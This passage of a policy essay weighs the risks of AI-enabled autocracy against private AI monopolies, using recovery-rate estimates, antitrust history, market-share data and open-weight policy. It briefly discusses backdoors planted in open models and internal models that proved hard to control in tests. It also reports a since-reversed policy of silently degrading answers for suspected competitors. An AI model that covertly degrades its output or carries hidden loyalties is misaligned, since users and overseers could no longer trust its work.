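Finally, there is no historical example of AI-backed rule, and everything people once built to last has changed or fallen. MacAskill compares this history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that constant change so far doesn't guarantee constant change in future, but not that change is about to end. His better argument is that people in the past died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. AI might remove those limits, but we can't tell from the data on 280 regimes how well it would do so.

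An analyst can represent this doubt by assigning, for example, a 90 per cent chance that the historical λ of 0.03 still applies and a 10 per cent chance that λ is zero. With the earlier figure of 4 units of harm a year, the expected loss is as follows.

| Discount rate | Loss if λ is 0.03 | Loss if λ is 0 | Expected loss | Share from the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 57 | 100 | 61 | 16% |
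| 1% | 100 | 400 | 130 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 129 | 4,000 | 516 | 78% |

The argument about permanent rule hardly changes the answer at a discount rate of 4 per cent, but at a rate near zero, even a small chance that it is right accounts for most of the expected loss.

### Whom widely available AI would help

Supporters of open weights often present them as protection against tyranny. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. They write that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, different actors could "keep each other in check". They recommend that AI companies share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, which might include courts, legislatures and rival firms. This is narrower than publishing the weights, and it would also work for capabilities too dangerous to publish.

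Wide access helps most before anyone is entrenched. V-Dem found that successful reversals usually depended on independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition and mass protest. Small organisations could use a good model to check official claims, draft legal challenges or coordinate volunteers in every district. If they could run it on their own machines, the government could not cut them off by pressuring a supplier.

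However, the government can download the same model. It also has the police files, the cameras, more computers and the legal power to arrest people, so the same software may be more useful to it than to its opponents. Open weights also spare an authoritarian government the risk of losing access to a closed foreign model. Repression doesn't require especially good AI, so a model several months behind the best may be good enough to sort informers' reports.

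The opposition would also be at a disadvantage if it had to rely on open models, the best of which have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That gap might not matter much in an election campaign, but Davidson and colleagues warn that once AI speeds up its own development, a lag of months could mean an enormous difference in capability. A ruler with the newest system would then face opponents with a much weaker one.

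Once a ruler has an automated army, a model on a citizen's laptop doesn't restore the power that soldiers and workers used to have because they could refuse to cooperate. Releasing weights can reduce exclusive access to AI models and may help outside experts learn to detect secret loyalties, but it does little about robots that openly obey one person. So openness probably does more to lower the chance of entrenchment than to raise the recovery rate, λ, afterwards. A developer who counts protection against tyranny as a benefit of release should include it in the probability of the error and be wary of counting it again in λ.

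### Estimates of λ for states

The ranges below are judgements. History supports the first two rows fairly well and the last two only indirectly.

| Situation | λ per year (judgement) | Time until half have ended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the first decade of decline | 0.03 to 0.1 | 7 to 23 years | Courts and elections may still work, but many recoveries don't last |
| Established autocracy that relies on people | 0.02 to 0.04 | 17 to 35 years | The historical length of spells |
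| Autocracy with a largely automated army and police, but strong foreign rivals | 0.003 to 0.02 | 35 to 230 years | Revolt becomes much harder, while war and failures of AI remain possible |
| AI-backed ruler with no serious rivals | 0 to 0.005 | 140 years or more | Only errors in the system itself, or the ruler's own choice, could end it |

The third row could be too low if automated forces were easy to hack or if foreign states were willing to fight. It could be too high if rulers learned to extend their power in the way MacAskill describes.

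Engineered pathogens, the slowest-fading harm from a released model, had an estimated λ of 0.01 to 0.1. An ordinary dictatorship falls inside that range. If restriction leads at worst to a familiar kind of autocracy, there is no reason to think that autocracy would outlast the danger from a model that helps people make pathogens. Only the last row is entirely below the range, and a state moves towards it as its ruler needs fewer people to stay in power. One practical indicator is how many soldiers, police officers and officials would have to cooperate for a government to stay in office after losing an election.

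## How hard a private monopoly over AI is to dislodge

A private monopoly over AI should be easier to end than a dictatorship, because a company has no army or police. If a court orders it to split up, the state will enforce the order, and if its product falls behind, customers can leave. However, some monopolies have lasted longer than most dictatorships, and an AI company may have ways to keep its lead that an oil company never had.

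### Three American monopolies

By 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil. Ohio's supreme court ordered the trust to dissolve in 1892, but its owners reorganised it under New Jersey's more permissive laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order splitting it into 34 companies. Standard Oil had been dominant for about 31 years, though competitors had already weakened it. Oil discoveries in Texas from 1901 supplied new companies such as Gulf and Texaco, and Standard's share of refining fell to roughly two thirds. Technical change did less to weaken it, because cars created demand for petrol just as electric light was replacing kerosene lamps.

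AT&T's telephone monopoly ended twice. Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies ran about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913 it promised the government it would limit both practices, and regulators then largely tolerated it as a supervised monopoly for about 70 years. In 1969 they let a small company, MCI, offer long-distance service by microwave radio, which didn't require laying cables across the country. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 a settlement separated its long-distance business from seven regional companies. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent to below 60 per cent within about ten years. New technology made competition possible, but rivals needed the law to reach AT&T's customers.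 In 2005, one of the regional companies bought AT&T and took its name.

Google still dominates search. Its share of American searches rose from about 80 per cent in 2009 to about 90 per cent later, and the Department of Justice describes the market as frozen for over a decade. The government sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

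In September 2025, Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He found that Google's lawful conduct, including the quality of its search engine, had also helped keep it dominant, and that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He instead barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results while they build their own systems. These terms last six years. When the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment in December 2025, it named OpenAI among the companies that would easily requalify each year.

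Google may still pay to be the default, but only for a year at a time. Mehta wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that banning the payments could do "crippling" harm to some of the companies that receive them. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs supporting the government, replies that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the money. The government has asked an appeals court to reverse the decision to allow the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. In a separate case in September 2026, another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business. American enforcers have now failed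 in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

Technical change may do more than the courts to weaken Google's monopoly. No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies did. Google's share of search has fallen from 92.9 per cent in 2023 to about 89.6 per cent, the steepest fall in its history, according to The Next Web's *Google is simultaneously the most dominant and most vulnerable*. Google's share would take nearly 60 years to halve if it kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, but about 13 years if its rivals' combined share kept growing at its own proportional rate. New technologies often spread in the second way, but three years of data are too few to show which forecast is better.

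Counting Google from 2009, the three companies have been dominant for a combined 119 years, and two of them lost that position. This gives a recovery rate, λ, of 2/119, or about 0.017 a year, which is lower than the 0.025 to 0.03 for spells of autocracy. The estimate of 0.017 is probably too low for monopolies in general, because these three are famous partly for lasting so long. BlackBerry and MySpace, for example, each led their markets for only a few years.

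A company can dominate for a long time without its control becoming entrenched, though. The decades of delay in breaking up Standard Oil and AT&T hurt their customers, but voters and courts never lost the power to act, and both companies obeyed the breakup orders.

### Who holds the AI market

Companies usually use AI models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) argues for open models partly on the grounds that three providers handle about 88 per cent of API use among large American companies. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The figure comes from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. The article repeats the figure accurately but leaves out how much the market had changed.

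| Provider | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

The leading company lost almost half its share in two years, while the three together increased their combined share. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The 2025 shares give about 2,800, while Google's 90 per cent of search gives more than 8,100. So a few companies dominate this part of the AI market, but none has a monopoly.

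The shares are year-old estimates based on a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers. A survey by the venture firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI still had about 56 per cent of companies' spending. Each investor's survey favours a company that the investor partly owns, and the two surveys may count different kinds of spending. Both found that OpenAI was losing share to Anthropic and Google.

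The market shares that Tully and colleagues report also approximate spending, so they understate the use of cheap models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites research showing that open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. If open models cost 80 per cent less for the same work, their 11 per cent share of spending in the Menlo survey would buy 38 per cent of the work.

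Shares of the consumer market are also shifting. In the year to early 2026, Google Gemini's share of the chatbot app market rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent and that of Elon Musk's Grok rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Some of Gemini's growth may reflect Google's existing power over how people reach the internet. PPC Land attributes Gemini's rise on desktop computers to a partnership with Apple and to its inclusion in Search, Android and Google's office software. Mehta applied his remedies to AI products to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

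New companies have also entered the market, and Björkegren reports that since 2023 the number of developers publishing open models has grown faster than the number making closed ones. In one online marketplace, open models' share changed with their price and quality relative to closed models, which suggests the two compete. But open models' share among large American companies dropped from 19 to 11 per cent in a year, partly because Meta had stopped releasing major new versions of Llama.

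The suppliers that all these developers depend on are more concentrated than the developers themselves. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. These suppliers earn more when they have many customers, so they have little reason to help one AI company shut out the others. But a government that controlled access to the suppliers could help one company do this.

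Tully and colleagues found that nearly half of venture funding in 2025 went to a handful of leading AI laboratories. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. Universities that produced much of the underlying research can no longer work at that scale. In the 1990s, a student with a better idea for a search engine could build one, but someone with a better idea for training a frontier model now has to persuade an investor or join one of the few companies that can test it.

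### How a lead could reinforce itself

Google's monopoly partly sustained itself. The default agreements brought Google more searches, which it used to improve its results, and more profit, which it could spend on the next agreements. State governments told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. A leading AI company can similarly spend its revenue on more chips and researchers.

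AI adds another way to reinforce a lead, because a model can help to build its successor. Suppose that each company's rate of progress depends only on how capable its current model is, and that one company is four months behind another. The follower will then reach every level of capability four months after the leader. The lag never changes, even if AI makes both companies much faster, but it covers more progress:

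Gap in capability ≈ lag × speed of progress

If AI made research ten times faster (an invented figure), a four-month lead would contain 40 months of progress at the old pace, about the time from ChatGPT's launch to the spring of 2026. A company could therefore gain an enormous advantage even if its lead in months stayed the same. That lead would grow only if the follower lacked something that makes the leader faster, such as chips, money or access to the leader's best models.

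METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. At the faster rate, a rival four months behind is as far behind in progress as a rival eight months behind was before. However, METR studied only Anthropic, and Anthropic's rivals may have sped up just as much.

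Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers accelerate. This may be a sensible precaution, but a company can have both safety and commercial reasons for the same secrecy. A regulator would need this kind of evidence to judge whether one company was widening its lead.

A company can also keep its strongest model for its own use. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.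 Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

If a company keeps its best model for internal use, rivals can't rent it for their own research or distil its answers, which are two of the usual ways to catch up. Internal use also hides the company's lead, since the recent gap of about four to seven months between open and closed models compares only public ones. If a closed company's internal model were six months ahead of its public one, it would be 10 to 13 months ahead of the best open model, and that lead wouldn't show up in market shares.

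Companies can also restrict what rivals do with public models. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using the model to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Such criticism might have less effect in a market with one leading supplier.

### Why no company has pulled away yet

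Leads in AI have so far been short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on most major tests when it was released in November 2025, but Anthropic released a stronger model for programming about a week later. Open models have stayed within months of the leading models. The longest lead that Tully and colleagues identify is Anthropic's 18 months at the top of the rankings for writing code, which helped it win an estimated 54 per cent of the market for AI coding.

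AI customers can also switch quickly, whereas a telephone customer in 1960 who disliked AT&T usually had no other phone company to switch to. Tully and colleagues describe how the coding tool Cursor gained on Microsoft's GitHub Copilot partly because Cursor's users could choose a new model the day it came out, while Copilot depended on Microsoft's choice of partners.

Prices also suggest competition, except at the top of the market. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July prices for seven models from five American developers. They ranged from $4.25 per million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. Buyers will apparently pay much more for the strongest model, although PitchBook cautions that these prices are a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task.

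Keeping a model internal gives a company only a limited advantage. The company can't sell the model, so it has to pay for the chips with revenue from weaker products, which rivals may soon match. A model that is too hard to control for release may also be dangerous to use for research. Axios describes such models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither has this advantage to itself.

This evidence makes a lasting monopoly look unlikely at present. But it comes mostly from a period when AI gave researchers modest help and companies sold their best models fairly soon after training them. If either condition has changed, past lead times are a poor guide to future ones.

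### When a monopoly becomes political control

A monopoly remains an ordinary economic harm as long as a court can order the company to change and expect it to obey, and customers, including the government, can eventually switch to another supplier. By that test, the state still has ample power over today's AI companies. Anthropic objected to the American order of June 2026 but disabled its two newest models within hours.

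The state loses some of this power if it can't function without the company. Mehta let Google continue its payments partly because other businesses depended on them. A judge would hesitate far more to disrupt the only supplier of the systems that collect taxes, run hospitals and direct the army. Officials would already know how much harm a shutdown would do, so the company wouldn't have to threaten anyone.

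A ruler could also take control of the company. Someone who wants to stay in office illegally would rather pressure one supplier than ten, and an obedient government has no reason to bring an antitrust case. The ruler would then use the state's power over the company, which can ordinarily undo a monopoly, to stay in office. The company's own leaders could instead use their exclusive access to help them seize the state.

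More than five years passed between the government's complaint against Google and the final judgment, and the appeals continue. A process that slow can work against a company whose advantage changes slowly, but an AI company's lead could become decisive before the trial begins.

The ranges below are judgements based on the three monopolies, recent changes in AI market share and the earlier estimates for states. OpenAI's market share fell from 50 to 27 per cent in two years, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3.

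| Situation | λ per year (judgement) | Time until half have ended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company with several rivals a few months behind | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 to 4 years | Customers can switch to a better model |
| Dominant company with weak rivals and working courts | 0.02 to 0.1 | 7 to 35 years | Lawsuits are slow, but new technology can help entrants |
| Dominant company that a ruler controls or the state can't replace | 0.003 to 0.04 | 17 to 230 years | Ending the monopoly requires political change |

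An analyst can include the risk of moving into the last row. Let c be the yearly chance that a monopoly turns into entrenched political control, and L the total loss if it does. For the monopoly, the earlier loss formula then becomes

(h + cL) / (λ + c + r)

In an example with invented figures, the monopoly does 0.4 units of harm a year, a tenth as much as political control, and L, the total discounted harm from political control, is 57 units. If the monopoly is displaced at a yearly rate (λ) of 0.03 and the discount rate is 4 per cent, its total discounted harm is 5.7 units, provided it can never become political control. A 1 per cent yearly chance of becoming political control raises the total to 12.1. With that same chance, the total is only 2.8 if competitors usually displace the leader within a few years, so that λ is 0.3.

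Frequent changes in which AI company leads therefore help mainly by leaving less time for a government to become dependent on one company or for a ruler to capture it. They help much less if a ruler can pressure all the leading companies at once. In the earlier story of the president and the three licensed companies, the opposition would gain nothing if another of the three developed the best model.

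## Whether open release is a binding commitment against monopoly

Nobody can recall published weights. So far this has counted as a drawback of release, but supporters of open models see it as an advantage. Once people have copies, the developer can't raise the price, withdraw the model or replace it with a version that customers like less, and a government can't make the developer switch it off. If that protection holds, a release might stop a few companies, or a ruler who controls them, from gaining lasting power over everyone else, and a developer might reasonably accept some risk of misuse in return. How much risk is reasonable depends on what a release makes permanent.

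### How giving up a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone can gain by giving up a choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. A promise to stand firm would be less convincing, because the general could break it. The tactic works only if the other side notices it and believes that nobody can reverse it.

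Publishing weights meets both conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital would gain $5 million from an AI system but must first spend $2 million adapting its records to a particular model. If a closed supplier charges $1 million for the model, the hospital comes out $2 million ahead. But once the hospital has spent the $2 million, it would pay almost $5 million rather than abandon the project. If the supplier then raises its price to $4 million, the hospital loses $1 million, so a hospital that foresees the increase won't start. If it can instead download the weights and run them for $1 million, it can go ahead without that risk.

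A long contract at a fixed price would solve part of this problem, but it wouldn't help if the supplier went bankrupt, or if a government ordered it to cut customers off, as one did in June 2026. According to 王 (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, a column about the hidden spread of Chinese models abroad, Thomson Reuters, the legal AI company Harvey and the makers of Cursor all began building their own models on Chinese open models instead of American closed ones within about six months. Harvey left OpenAI even though OpenAI is one of its investors. 王 thinks the companies feared being cut off by a supplier or a government, though lower prices may also explain the moves.

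Schelling also pointed out that it is useless to threaten someone who can't comply. A president who wants to deprive the opposition of AI could threaten to jail the head of a closed developer unless the company shut down the opposition's accounts. The head of a company that had published its weights could truthfully answer that it had no way to cut the opposition off, so the president would gain nothing from the threat.

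### The case for open models at the frontier

Ben Brooks makes the economic case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI had published an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before it launched the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta had delayed its largest open model. Brooks saw an unspoken consensus forming among developers: "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". If that continues, he argues, businesses and public agencies will have to automate their work with tools they can only rent from a handful of companies. Customers have to trust a closed supplier to keep any promise of privacy and continued access, whereas running the weights on their own machines gives them a technical assurance.

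Brooks would permit open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. That claim is much harder to defend now that GLM-5.3 can write working exploits for a popular browser. His argument about dependence doesn't rely on it, but his standard of evidence is lopsided. He requires confident evidence of danger before anyone restricts a model, but his own warning about "digital feudalism" is a forecast. Confident evidence of danger may also arrive only after the weights are public.

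The political case is more concrete. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. She also may not be able to pay without a card from a bank the company trusts. An open model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of activists to use AI. These activists have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

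These examples come from someone who runs the training, so they show that activists find AI useful but give little evidence about whether it has weakened any government. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. And a private model isn't necessarily trustworthy. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. Such a model may repeat the Communist Party's account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or contain a hidden fault that someone planted during training. Running it offline removes neither problem, and a Chinese dissident would have particular reason to worry about both.

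Still, a release protects privacy better than any other benefit. The Atlantic Council notes that an open model running on a user's own hardware sends no data elsewhere, so the developer receives none that a government could demand.

### A release doesn't cover the next model

In the early 1980s IBM wanted more than one supplier for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel let a rival, AMD, make its designs too. Computer makers could build on Intel's chips without depending on Intel alone. In 1985 Intel launched a much better processor, the 386, and refused to share it. By then much software ran only on chips of this type, and Intel was practically the sole supplier of the 386 until AMD released its own version in 1991. The earlier licences had committed Intel to sharing the older chips, but those chips mattered less every year.

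AI developers have changed their policies just as freely. OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it released its first language model openly. Björkegren recounts that it later released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. It then published no open language model for about five years. Meta once called open source a way to "control our own destiny", then cited new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable models, and published open weights again in 2026 with Muse Spark Open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese company Baidu moved from a closed strategy to openly releasing some of its flagship models. None of these companies had made a binding commitment about future models.

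The supply of American open models can depend on who runs Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, and a safeguard against concentrated power shouldn't depend on one person. Gladstein writes that when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, people in the industry feared that the company's support for open models might dwindle. Huang was back within two weeks.

Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) write in *Project Greenhouse* that an organisation that has built on someone else's weights can keep the version it has and train it further, but the next version may be closed, come with a stricter licence or suit its needs less well. The organisation can't rebuild the model with different data or a different design from the weights alone, so it may reach a "dead end". Countries face this risk too. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift counts six national model projects built wholly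 or partly on the French company Mistral's models, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, and warns that many others will need a new base if Meta keeps its best models closed.

Licences can change between versions too. 王 reports that products using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 must display the model's name prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or earn over $20 million a month. That condition is mild, and a company can read it before building anything, but it can't know what the licence for a future model will require.

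A developer could make a stronger commitment by also publishing the training data and code, so that others could rebuild and change the model. Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, did this for a small model that sorts search results by relevance. They trained it from scratch on public data, using no more than a handful of specialised chips for most of the work, and it was competitive with similar tools built on companies' weights. They consider it unrealistic to compete with an industrial laboratory across general reasoning, coding and drug discovery. People can therefore build narrow tools without relying on a company's weights, but anyone who wants a general model near the frontier still has to wait for a rich developer to publish one.

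### What Beijing can stop

Most of the strongest open models come from China, so one government can decide whether more of them appear. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The most restrictive option was to bar public release.

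In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concluded that officials were settling on three tiers. Companies could publish basic models freely, the government would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive ones would stay inside China.

On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies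 in advance until the final list takes effect.

The exemption is good evidence for part of the commitment argument. A government that wants tighter control of AI has left already published weights alone, as the Biden administration did in its January 2025 rule. But the same draft would give officials a say over future models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as showing that Beijing could shut off the supply, and *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights.

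The draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If officials refused a licence for a model's weights, foreign customers could still rent the model from its Chinese developer, but the developer could read their requests and cut them off. Businesses that had chosen Chinese models to escape a supplier's control would again depend on a closed supplier.

China's reasons for openness may not last either. Cheung and Wang describe it as a response to a shortage of computing power that also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five reasons, including prestige and undermining American laboratories' revenue. A company that gives away a product to weaken its rivals has less reason to continue once they are weak. In the worst case, free models would drive other developers out of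 the market, and the remaining companies would then stop releasing their weights.

The number of open developers is therefore a poor guide to how secure the supply is. Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers publish models near the frontier and each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping within five years. If they decide independently, the chance that all six stop is about 1 in 1,400. If four of the six are Chinese, and there is also a 30 per cent chance that Beijing bans all four from publishing, the chance that all six stop rises to about 1 in 36. An American ban on open releases would likewise stop the other two together.

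### Who owns the hardware

A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it, and the largest models, such as Kimi K3, matter most to a monopoly at the frontier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China is repeating Huawei's strategy for telephone networks. Its companies give away the weights and sell the more expensive equipment and services around them, so the customer still becomes dependent.

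This dependence is still weaker than dependence on a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same weights and customers can switch between them without retraining anything. But a government can pressure all the hosts in its territory, and nearly all hosts need chips from the same few suppliers. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that computing power becomes the deciding factor as Chinese and American models approach parity. If so, publishing weights removes one source of monopoly power but makes control of computing power a more important one.

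### Evidence on what openness has done

No study has tested whether open releases prevent monopoly. Three have measured something related.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For many results they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14 per cent of the most recent year's downloads.

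So three very large companies lost their lead among open models within a few years, faster than Standard Oil, AT&T or Google lost theirs. But downloads are only a rough proxy for use, and the data omit models that were removed from the site before the researchers collected them. More importantly, the study measures competition among open models, so it can't show whether they weaken closed ones. Longpre and colleagues cite other research that puts closed models at 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. Most downloads are also of tiny models. The median in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 7,000 times as many, and the median has grown far more slowly than the mean. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, so fewer users can rebuild the models they rely on.

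Björkegren studied bond yields around 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return investors require for holding it. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Investors may expect open models to lead more companies to borrow and invest, to speed up growth, or to increase the risk of catastrophe. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and with only 47 releases, other events at the same time may have caused the pattern.

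Share prices are a more direct test. If investors thought open models would limit monopoly profits, shares in the large technology companies should do worse around open releases than around closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia did. When the 2025 releases are included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases than around closed ones. Many of these results were not statistically significant. On this evidence, investors haven't consistently treated open models as a threat to the largest companies.

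The third study, *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), examines why developers publish their models, which affects whether they will continue. Jamison and Yu gathered data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, and scored each for openness on six features, such as its licence and training data. They then built an economic model in which a developer chooses how open to be and other companies choose which model to build on. They set the costs of openness so that the economic model reproduced the developers' actual choices, and estimated that the immediate benefits would cover less than half of those costs. Developers apparently expect to recover the rest later, because companies that adapt an open model produce data and techniques that help improve the next one.

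If this is right, developers will keep publishing only while they expect that later reward. The study also found that extra openness attracts fewer additional users as a model gets better. The estimated benefit reaches zero at about 0.43 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The median model scores 0.17, but the best models in the sample score above 0.43. The incentive to publish would then be weakest for the models that could do most to check a monopoly. However, Jamison and Yu assume rather than show that openness becomes more costly near the frontier. Their estimate of how much outside users improve the next model relies on only 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. Moonshot and Z.ai, which published some of the strongest open models of 2026, aren't in the data.

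### Whether an older model is enough

If developers stopped releasing new open models tomorrow, people would keep the ones they have, and the best of these would limit what a closed supplier could charge. Suppose a closed model is worth $100 a month to a small firm, and an open one is worth $80 and costs $5 to run. The open model would leave the firm $75 better off, so the firm won't pay more than $25 for the closed one. If the closed model improves until it is worth $300, the limit rises to $225. The old open model still saves the firm $75 a month, but that is now a quarter of the closed model's value, down from three quarters.

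If the open models were four months behind when publication stopped, they would be 28 months behind two years later. Users could slow the gap's growth by training the old weights further. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on one test of hacking skill without changing the base model, but few users have the resources of a leading laboratory.

How much the growing lag matters depends on the task. A model that can translate a leaflet or summarise a court judgment today will still be able to do so in ten years. In a contest, however, a model's usefulness depends on what the other side has.

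| Power that people want to check | Would an older open model be enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising prices for routine work | Mostly | Customers can go back to the older model |
| Cutting off or spying on a user | Yes, for anyone with suitable hardware | The model needs no connection to its developer |
| Pulling ahead in AI research | Only for a short time | The leader's advantage grows every month |
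| Ruling with automated police and soldiers | No | Citizens would need force or legal power as well |

Open release is therefore a fairly strong commitment against ordinary commercial abuses, but a weak one against the kinds of control that would be hardest to end. A single release could also create a biological risk that outlasts most of the protection it gives against a dominant developer. A model capable enough to help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous until biological defences improve, however capable newer models become.

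A steady supply of open models from several countries would be worth much more, because it would keep the lag short. But a developer deciding whether to release one model can count only what that release adds to the supply. If it leaves out any harm that occurs after it expects a rival to match its model, it has to leave out the protection after that date too.

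## Whether one mistake brings on the other

Either mistake could lead to the other, although the comparison so far has treated their probabilities and recovery rates as unrelated. A developer might publish a model to keep power dispersed, and a disaster involving that model could then give a government a reason to concentrate power. Or a government might restrict a model to stop it spreading, and so push customers and money towards foreign rivals who publish theirs. If either happens often, the risk of each choice includes the risk of the opposite error.

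### From a disaster to emergency control

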